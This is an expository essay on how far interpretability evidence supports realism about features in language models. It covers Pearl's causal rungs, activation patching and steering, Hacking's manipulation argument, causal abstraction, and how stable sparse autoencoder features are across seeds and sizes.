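An intervention can change all of a component's output or only part of it. In patching, a researcher might run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", save one component's activation, and insert it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are. Steering adds αv to an activation h, where v is the chosen direction and α sets the strength.

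Joshi and colleagues use a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to say what such experiments establish. Pearl divided causal questions into three rungs, and evidence for a lower rung isn't enough to answer a question on a higher one. Their example is refusal:

| Rung | Question | Claim the evidence supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go with refusals? | Someone can decode refusal from this layer | The model represents or computes refusal here |
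| Intervention | Does changing the activations change whether the model refuses? | Changing them here affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work against new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | For one harmful prompt that the model answered, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have caused a refusal on this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

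Probes provide evidence of association, while patching and steering provide evidence from intervention. Joshi and colleagues classify attribution as evidence of association, which is debatable because a gradient gives the exact effect of a very small change. But to learn the effect of removing a feature entirely, a researcher still has to remove it or rely on an approximation.

They think most claims on the counterfactual rung are out of reach because these claims require a model of everything that would have stayed the same. This is a serious obstacle in medicine, where a doctor can't give a patient a drug, observe the result, then return to the same moment and withhold it. An interpretability researcher can do almost exactly that by running the same prompt again with one activation changed, because the network is deterministic apart from rounding and the random choice of words. For a precisely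 stated change to activations, the network itself serves as the required model. It is still difficult to say what would have happened "if the model hadn't represented the prompt as harmful", because many different changes to the activations might count as removing that representation.

We can observe the effect of a particular patch by recording the model's replies with and without it. We still have to infer that the patch changed the model's representation of refusal, and not something else that affects refusals.

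### Claims that go beyond the evidence

In their survey of 186 claims, Joshi and colleagues compared the rung of each claim's method with the rung its wording suggested. Of the 185 claims they could score, the wording matched the method in 46.5%, was one rung too high in 41.1% and was two rungs too high in 12.4%. Circuit papers had the highest rate of mismatch, at 64% on average. Mismatches were about as common in abstracts (53.3%) as in the rest of the text (52.9%), so lack of space doesn't explain the strong wording.

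These figures are uncertain because they depend on how the claims were annotated. Claude Opus 4.5 made the original annotations under human supervision, and seven models then repeated them using the same instructions. The share of claims labelled too strong ranged from 34% to 66% across the seven models. Opus 4.5 labelled 41.9% too strong on the repeat, compared with 53.5% in the original. The instructions treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, while Joshi and colleagues' checklist for other researchers lists "X encodes Y" under association, so a reader may find it hard to know which sense an author meant. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified the 12 claims that were too strong only because of such conventional wording, the overall share fell to 47%.

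Papers often report that patching a component changes a behaviour and then call the component "the mechanism" for it. Patching shows that changing the component is enough to alter the behaviour, but other components might do the same job. It also doesn't show that the component is necessary. The neurons for "an", for example, could make up for each other.

### Removing a dictionary feature

A well-controlled intervention can still give good evidence for a limited claim. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used weights alone to predict which words a dictionary feature promotes. A feature adds its direction to the residual stream, and multiplying that direction by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token. For one feature in Gemma-2-9B, the ten highest-scoring tokens included "freezer", "refrigeration" and "frozen". Liu and Deng looked for features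 whose top tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and stood out clearly from the rest.

They then removed 100 such features from each of 16 layers, eight in Gemma-2-9B and eight in Llama-3.1-8B, testing each feature on the prompt where it was most active. As a control, they removed a feature of the same size that was active at the same position but had no coherent group of tokens. In 88–100% of pairs, removing the predicted feature changed the score of its top token more than removing the control did. The median change across layers was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the predicted features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the controls.

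This rules out the explanation that removing anything of that size would have had the same effect. The prediction also came from the weights before the intervention, so nobody could fit the label to the result. But the experiment tests what a direction does, not whether the model treats it as a unit. For example, removing the giraffe direction from the activation (1, 1) in network A leaves (0, 0). This turns off both the "tall" and "spotted" neurons, so the intervention has a large effect even though nothing in the network detects giraffes.

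### Hacking's argument

In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that we have good reason to think something we can't see is real once we can manipulate it to investigate other parts of nature. He described physicists who designed equipment around what electrons do and used it to fire electron beams at a target. They did this to learn about the weak force, which was much less well understood at the time.

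Unlike the no-miracles argument, this one doesn't start from the success of a theory. Two physicists can disagree about the correct theory of electrons and still use the same electron gun. The correct prediction from Fresnel's theory is evidence for the aether under the no-miracles argument, but not under this one, because nobody ever used the aether as a tool to change something else.

Steering seems to meet Hacking's standard. Researchers can steer along a refusal direction to make a model refuse harmless requests, and can use the same direction to study how later layers produce a refusal. A realist might say that if electrons are real because physicists can fire them at things, then features that researchers can strengthen or weaken are real too.

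However, the argument supports belief only in what the researcher manipulates. A hook adds numbers to an activation, and nobody doubts that the activation exists. Believing in a refusal feature requires the further claim that the model normally uses the added direction to represent refusal. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how that claim can be false even when the intervention has the intended effect.

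### Manipulating a direction that the model doesn't use

To patch only along a direction v, a researcher replaces the score of one activation along v with the score of another and leaves everything else alone:

patched activation = act_B + (score_A − score_B) × v

Here act_B is the original activation on prompt B, and the scores are those of prompts A and B along v.

A hypothetical model answers "John" if the total r + q is positive and "Mary" if it is negative. An attention step supplies r, which is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B. An MLP has two hidden neurons with activations (p, q), which are (2, 0) on prompt A and (−2, 0) on prompt B. The matrix after them gives p zero weight, so the first neuron distinguishes the prompts but has no effect on the answer. The second neuron could affect the answer but is 0 on both prompts, so attention alone determines the model's answers to them.

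The next patch is from A into B along v = (1, 1)/√2. The scores are 1.41 for A and −1.41 for B, so the formula adds 2.83 × v = (2, 2) to B's activation, which becomes (0, 2).

| Patched from A into B | Activation | Total on B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−2, 0) | −1 + 0 = −1 | Mary |
| Both neurons | (2, 0) | −1 + 0 = −1 | Mary |
| The second neuron only | (−2, 0) | −1 + 0 = −1 | Mary |
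| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 2) | −1 + 2 = 1 | John |

The direction distinguishes the prompts, and patching along it changes the answer from "Mary" to "John". But patching the whole MLP, which includes this direction, has no effect. Patching along the direction changes the answer because it uses the difference in the first neuron to switch on the second, producing an activation that neither prompt produces alone.

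Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model that had to work out which of two people in a sentence received something. They used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching along it has the desired effect. The search found a direction that seemed to encode the position of the names, even though it was in an MLP layer that contributed almost nothing to the task. The problem also affects attempts to find where a model stores facts. Patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to a simple edit of the weights, so a researcher may successfully edit a fact at a layer that doesn't contain it.

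Makelov and colleagues find one defense of the direction implausible, namely that the MLP represents the name along both (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 and the two effects normally cancel. The arithmetic allows this, since the activation (2, 0) has the same score along both directions and q depends on the difference between the two scores. They object that similar pairs should exist in nearly every MLP layer between two components that communicate a feature, so all these layers would have to represent the feature and then cancel it out.

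In the same task, they also found a direction that the model does seem to use. It was where earlier work on the circuit had led them to expect it, and further experiments confirmed its role, so they don't conclude that patching is useless. They also think patches to the residual stream are less likely to mislead. A researcher can at least check whether patching the whole component has an effect and whether the patched activation is one the model might normally produce.

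The example shows that being able to use a direction as a tool is not enough for Hacking's argument. The network does respond to the direction, but the direction plays no part in how the network normally chooses a name. Electrons, in contrast, behave much the same in an ordinary wire as in a physicist's beam.

### Steering tested again

Hacking's physicists also knew their electrons well enough to rely on them in new equipment. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined whether researchers can rely on dictionary features in the same way. They tried to reproduce two of Anthropic's claims about Claude 3 Sonnet, that sparse autoencoders find interpretable features and that people can steer a model with those features. They didn't have access to Claude's internals, so they used public autoencoders for Llama 3.1.

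In one of Anthropic's demonstrations, researchers set a feature labelled "transit infrastructure" to five times its maximum activation. When asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, the model originally said to walk, but after this change it said to walk across the bridge. Ronge and colleagues reproduced this basic kind of steering in Llama, but whether it worked depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context. They also found unexpected activations, and features on similar themes that were difficult to tell apart.

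An automated label is generated from texts on which a feature is active, without testing how the feature affects the output. Researchers then check the label by steering with the feature to see whether the output changes as the label suggests. This check is much weaker if they can try several layers and strengths until one works. If a mislabelled feature has an independent 5% chance of producing a convincing result at each setting, the chance of at least one convincing result in 20 settings is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Choosing the layer and strength before looking at the results would avoid this problem.

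Ronge and colleagues conclude that current methods often aren't reliable enough for uses where safety is at stake, and they recommend that researchers concentrate on predicting and controlling what models write. They studied a different model with different autoencoders and had to assume that similar models contain similar features, so their results don't show that Anthropic's demonstrations were wrong. Fragile steering is also compatible with realism, because pushing a genuine feature far beyond its normal range could have odd effects. But Hacking's argument relies on an analogy with a dependable tool, and fragile steering undermines that analogy.

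### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction sets a stricter standard than an effect in the right direction. By this standard, a network implements an algorithm if each step of the algorithm corresponds to something in the network, and changing one has the same consequences as changing the other. To test this, researchers map the algorithm's variables to the network's activations. They then perform interchange interventions, in which they take a variable's value from one input, insert it while the network processes another, and check whether the output matches what the algorithm would give with the same change.

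Suppose an algorithm adds three numbers by first computing S = a + b and then S + c. On the input (1, 1, 4), the answer is 6. If we replace S with its value from the input (2, 3, 7), which is 5, the algorithm gives 5 + 4 = 9. A network that implements the algorithm should also give 9 after the corresponding replacement.

Passing this test doesn't show that the network computes the algorithm's intermediate step. Suppose one layer only stores a, b and c, and a later step adds all three at once. We can map the stored activation to S, b and c, where S = a + b. Setting S to 5 while keeping b = 1 and c = 4 means changing the first stored number to 4, and the network then outputs 4 + 1 + 4 = 9. The intervention gives the right output for every pair of inputs, although no part of the network computes a + b before it computes the answer. An algorithm that adds b and c first also passes. The map computes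 the intermediate step, much as the two-layer probe computed the exclusive-or.

The map in this example is linear, like most maps in such research, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter and colleagues prove that without this restriction, and under fairly mild assumptions, there is a map that matches any given network to any given algorithm. Roughly, if every input produces a different activation, a sufficiently powerful map can compute the input from the activation, compute what the algorithm would do, and produce a new activation that makes the network give the required answer. In one experiment, they perfectly matched randomly initialised language models to an algorithm for the task with two names, even though those models couldn't perform the task.

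A successful match is therefore evidence only if the map is too simple to compute the algorithm itself. Restricting maps to linear ones assumes that the model's features are linear, which is one of the claims researchers hoped to test. If they restrict the maps too much, they may miss a variable that the network represents in a circle, like the days of the week, but if they restrict them too little, they can match the network to any algorithm they like.

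Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing a map on some prompts and testing it on others of a different kind, since a map that only memorises suitable activations should fail. The map in the three-number example would pass even this test, because it works for every input. To reject it, we would have to check the connections between layers and find that nothing adds a and b separately.

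## Whether independent methods find the same features

Researchers can also test a feature by searching for it again. If a network contains a refusal feature, two searches that start from different random numbers should both find it. If the method creates the feature, changing the method's settings should change the result, and the method may find features even in an untrained network. Neither outcome is conclusive alone, because two searches can have the same flaw and any search can miss a real feature, so it also matters which features recur and why.

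### Dictionaries from different seeds

A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Two autoencoders with different seeds may learn the same directions in a different order, so researchers have to pair up the directions before comparing them. They measure how close two directions are by cosine similarity, which for directions of length one is the score of one direction along the other. For example, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. Most studies count 0.7 or more as a match, which allows an angle of up to about 45°. By chance alone, the best match for a given direction among 16,000 random ones in a space of 768 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.15.

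Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the output of one MLP in Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each had 32,768 directions, and both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the random seed differed. They used an algorithm to pair the directions across the two autoencoders so as to maximize average similarity, once for the weights that detect each feature and once for the weights that write it back. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this standard, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their features. For autoencoders with about 131,000 directions trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

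Comparing more runs raised the share of matched features only a little. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 on a test of whether it picks out the right texts. Its nearest partner in the other dictionary responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. A feature with a readable label may therefore not appear in another run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features a model uses. Still, 30% or 42% is far more agreement than chance would produce, so the activations must determine a good part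 of the result.

### Which features return

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same activations from the seventh layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 autoencoders had a match. About half of the features, which they call stable, had a match in at least 95% of the runs, and about a tenth, which they call unstable, had a match in at most 5%.

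The result depended on how the autoencoder enforced sparsity. A TopK autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths for each token and sets the rest to zero. A ReLU autoencoder uses the sparsity penalty described earlier, and a JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each feature.

| Autoencoder | Features active per token | Variation in activations explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
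|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

We would expect this if features were partly products of the method. More training reduced the problem, but the unstable share for the TopK version levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

However, the unstable features mattered much less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some stable features from the reconstruction, and in a separate test removed four times as many unstable ones, which more than made up for stable features being active about 2.4 times as often. Removing the stable features still did far more damage, both to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. The explanations of the two groups also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of those for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while stable features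 more often concerned phrases, grammar and broader meanings.

A feature can also be unstable because two runs describe the same thing in different ways. Suppose a network represents some property in a plane, as it may do for the days of the week. Feature strengths can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs at least three directions to cover the plane. One run might learn directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another might learn 60°, 180° and 300°. Each direction is then 60° from the nearest ones in the other run, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of the features match even though both runs found the same plane.

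Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 planted features in 32 dimensions. 80 of the features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. The 80 appeared in nearly every run and closely matched the planted directions, but the 20 appeared only about a quarter of the time, even though they were also in the data.

The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear. The unstable features from one run occupied nearly the same region of activation space as those from another run. But the region's effective dimension was about 60% of that of the whole space, so even a random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside it. Some of the overlap is therefore unsurprising. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results do not prove that every unstable feature arises in this way.

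### Agreement that researchers build in

Runs can also agree because they share a starting point. Other researchers found good matches between features in neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models, using a public collection of autoencoders called Gemma Scope. Paulo and Belrose learned from its developers that every autoencoder started from the same seed, and they think the good matches probably depend on that shared seed.

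*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) confirms that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the same features. It compares autoencoders trained on small samples of activations with ones trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, a BatchTopK autoencoder (a variant of TopK) for Gemma-2-2B reconstructed activations nearly as well as the 500-million-token version, but only 2% of its features had a close match in that version. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

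Looser standards of agreement can be misleading. Even with 5 million tokens, matching features by their detecting weights and by their writing weights gave the same partner for 67% of features. But in one pair from another autoencoder, with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one feature responded to words about medicine and the other to mathematical expressions and code. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, both features have the same position in their respective dictionaries. That would be very unlikely if each autoencoder had started from its own random weights, so the runs probably shared a seed. If they did, fully independent runs might have agreed less.

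Gerasimov and colleagues describe some of the ways researchers have proposed to make dictionaries more consistent. One ties the directions to typical examples in the data, another trains the autoencoder on text the model wrote, and a third orders the features so that the first few have to give a rough reconstruction alone. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, kept those that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary, which reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one.

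These methods help researchers compare results between laboratories, but the extra consistency isn't always evidence that the features belong to the model. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time, apart from reversals of sign, because its definition generally allows only one answer. That doesn't show that the network computes with principal components. Likewise, if developers make an autoencoder consistent by adding a rule for choosing between equally good codes, the agreement may come from the rule rather than the model.

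### Dictionaries of different sizes

Developers also choose how many directions a dictionary has. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* examines whether any size gives a canonical set of features, one that is unique, complete, and made of parts that can't be divided further. It compares eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 directions, by adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the feature has to replace its counterparts there instead.

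Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". On texts where this feature was active, the smaller dictionary's average error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 on other texts. The larger dictionary's error rose by only half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52, so the smaller dictionary had failed to capture some information rather than capturing it with different features.

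The researchers looked for features that combine others by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary, treating each direction as an activation. A direction for Albert Einstein was approximately a sum of directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. In a test on 1,000 such features, GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a feature's parts and picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of a small dictionary trained directly on GPT-2.

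So a large dictionary isn't a list of the smallest parts. But the sums accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, and the rest could include something specific to Einstein. The decomposition also doesn't show that GPT-2 handles Einstein only through the parts. As with the giraffe, we would have to check whether later layers respond to the combination itself.

The size of a dictionary can also affect which texts activate a feature. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a feature, then checked whether the new texts activated it too. Of 1,347 features with very good interpretability scores, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts. The quality of the texts does not explain these failures, because people who compared the texts that failed to activate a feature with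 the original examples judged 79% to be indistinguishable from them, versus 83% for real examples.

Features in wider dictionaries responded to fewer of the new texts on average. One known cause is absorption. If a dictionary has a direction for Border Collies, its "dog" direction may stop responding to them, because training favors using fewer directions. Features labelled "dog" in two dictionaries can therefore respond to different dogs. The trend with size is somewhat uncertain, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude features that were rare or needed a lot of context. This removed 51% of the features at the smallest Gemma Scope size they tested and 79% at the largest.

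### Features in untrained networks

If a method finds convincing features in an untrained network, its findings about trained networks deserve less trust. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test, which resembles the random-weight tests of saliency maps, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size.

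For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote an explanation based on texts where the feature was active. It was then shown texts with certain tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens activate the feature. In the smallest model, explanations scored lower for the random copies than for the trained network, but in larger models the scores were often close. As a control, Heap and colleagues used a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that "dog" never had the same vector twice. Scores then fell almost to chance.

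The control helps to explain the result. Suppose "dog" always starts as the vector (1, 0), and a layer of random weights turns this into (0.3, −1.2). Every "dog" still arrives at the same place, so an autoencoder can learn a direction for it. More generally, if activations are sums of a few feature directions, x = Dz, then multiplying them by any matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The code z is unchanged, and the directions are now WD. A real layer isn't purely linear, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random networks with a nonlinear step could also preserve this structure, and perhaps strengthen it.

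The features in random networks therefore reflect real differences in the activations, which do distinguish "dog" from other words, but the network didn't learn to make that distinction. A high score shows that a direction follows a pattern in the text, but not that training produced the match. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they counted how many distinct tokens activated each feature. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect of more abstract features. In random networks, most features still responded to only one or a few tokens.

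Comparing autoencoders trained with different seeds also helps distinguish trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, although automatic explanations could still score well. They used the same autoencoder settings for both networks, so the difference must come from the activations. This is some of the best evidence for realism from these comparisons, because it ties the agreement between runs to what the network learned.

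### Frequently active features

Sparse autoencoders are supposed to learn features that are rarely active, but some of the features they learn are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. Researchers suspected that these dense features were errors in training, and another experiment tested whether they came from the model or the training procedure.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) identified the subspace spanned by the dense features of an autoencoder for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed this subspace from the model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. If the training procedure alone produced dense features, they should have come back, but far fewer did. When the researchers instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense features, dense features returned much as before. The results were similar for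 autoencoders with 16,384 and 32,768 directions.

This is good evidence that something in the activations gives rise to dense features, but it doesn't show that each dense feature is a unit in the model. Most of the densest features came in pairs that pointed in nearly opposite directions, which suggests that some are not separate units. If the model stores a quantity that ranges from −3 to 3 along one line, an autoencoder needs one direction for the positive values and another for the negative ones, because its feature strengths can't be negative. The method would then have split a single line in the model into two features.

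The experiment also doesn't show whether the model uses the subspace. Sun and colleagues found evidence that it does for some of these features. One pair tracked how uncertain the model was about the next token, and removing the information along the pair's line changed that uncertainty. The effect shrank when they held the model's rescaling step fixed, which suggests that the line affects uncertainty partly through that step.

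Different models and methods also agree to some extent. Lan and others, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that the spaces spanned by dictionary features are similar across language models even when individual features are not. Transcoders often rediscover single neurons in later layers. Here too, agreement is strongest for subspaces and for units that the architecture already favours.

### How training can miss features that exist

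A realist can say that seeds disagree largely because training doesn't always find the best dictionary. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A layer has two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with strength 1 and never active together. An autoencoder with two directions could give one to each feature and make no errors.

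Suppose that training instead reaches a state in which one direction responds to both features and reconstructs either of them as (0.5, 0.5). The other direction never becomes active and writes nothing. The squared error for each feature is

(1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)² = 0.5

which makes a total of 1. Training normally reduces errors by following the gradient, but here the gradient is zero:

- While the shared direction has strength 1 for both features, (0.5, 0.5) is the best compromise between them.
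- While it writes (0.5, 0.5), a strength of 1 is the best choice for each feature.
- Changing only what the unused direction detects doesn't help, because it writes nothing.
- Changing only what the unused direction writes doesn't help either, because it is never active.

Training can therefore stop there, although both features exist and a perfect dictionary is available. Tang and colleagues call such states spurious partial minima, and prove that they are common under a simplified error that assumes very sparse features. One exists whenever the detecting weights can sort the features into groups, with one direction for each group and more than one feature in some group. Developers often restart directions that have stopped being active, and the theory suggests why this helps. In an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, restarting them lowered the final error.

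Two runs that get stuck in different states will disagree even if the network has one true set of features. Paulo and Belrose also attribute disagreement between seeds to the many states in which training can settle. So disagreement is weaker evidence against realism than it first appears. But the theorem assumes that true features exist and add up linearly, so it can't be evidence that language models have them.

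### Tests with known answers

Researchers can check a method directly when they know which features it should find. Tang and colleagues built artificial 768-dimensional activations from 1,000 planted features, each inactive at least 99% of the time, and trained dictionaries with 16,000 directions on these activations. They counted a feature as recovered if its similarity to some learned direction was above 0.95.

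| Method | Planted features recovered | Average similarity of best match |
|---|---|---|
| TopK autoencoder | 84.9% | 0.983 |
| Crosscoder (a dictionary shared between several layers) | 56.4% | 0.940 |
| Transcoder | 23.6% | 0.838 |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 0% | 0.237 |
| ReLU autoencoder | 0% | 0.205 |

The TopK autoencoder did well but missed about 15% of the features, even though the data met its assumptions. The ReLU autoencoder, which was the most consistent across seeds on GPT-2, recovered none. This contrast is weak evidence, because the ReLU autoencoder's average similarity of 0.205 is barely better than random directions would achieve, so it may have been badly tuned. Still, a method can be consistent across seeds and wrong, and only a test with known answers would reveal the error.

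Tang and colleagues also fixed a few of the autoencoder's directions to known features. This raised the TopK autoencoder's recovery of the remaining features to 87.6%. Real image data had no known features, so they used the average activation for each image category instead. An ordinary TopK autoencoder matched none of these averages closely, and fixing 30 of them raised the share closely matched to 24%. However, nobody knows whether the image model has one direction for each category, so an autoencoder that doesn't match the averages might still have found the model's features.

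A planted-feature test can show that a method fails even under ideal conditions, which is a good reason to distrust it elsewhere. Success is less informative, because the researchers have built in the assumptions that are in doubt for language models: that features are directions, that they are sparse, and that there is a definite list of them. The planted features also need not form hierarchies, like "dog" and "Border Collie", or shapes, like the circle of weekdays.

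Board games are more realistic, because the network learns its own features while researchers know the rules and the position of every piece. Heap and colleagues report that in earlier work on chess, sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones, which differs from their own results on language. They suggest that individual concepts in language tend to be rare, so even a random network passes on sparse, meaningful patterns, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. If they are right, a test that separates real features from artefacts in chess may not work in language.

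Knowing the board position doesn't tell us how the network represents it, as the Othello probes showed. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by translating a program into a network's weights, so that each step has a known place. A method that couldn't find the steps there would be hard to trust. But such a network hasn't been through training, which may spread one computation over many units or mix several in the same units.

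Even full knowledge of a network may not determine a single explanation of it. Suppose a network says whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are different. In its last hidden layer, three neurons each have activation 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they don't, and the network answers "yes" if the total is above 0.5. If we keep any one or two of these neurons and set the rest to zero, the network still answers correctly on every input. Including the full set of three, seven circuits therefore reproduce its behaviour perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't give a single answer either, because three of them have only one neuron.

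Three research teams could each publish a different neuron as the circuit for this task, and all their experiments would succeed. They would disagree because they had looked for "the" circuit in a network that has several, so their disagreement wouldn't mean that any of the neurons was a product of the method. They could resolve it by reporting that any one of the three neurons is enough for the task.
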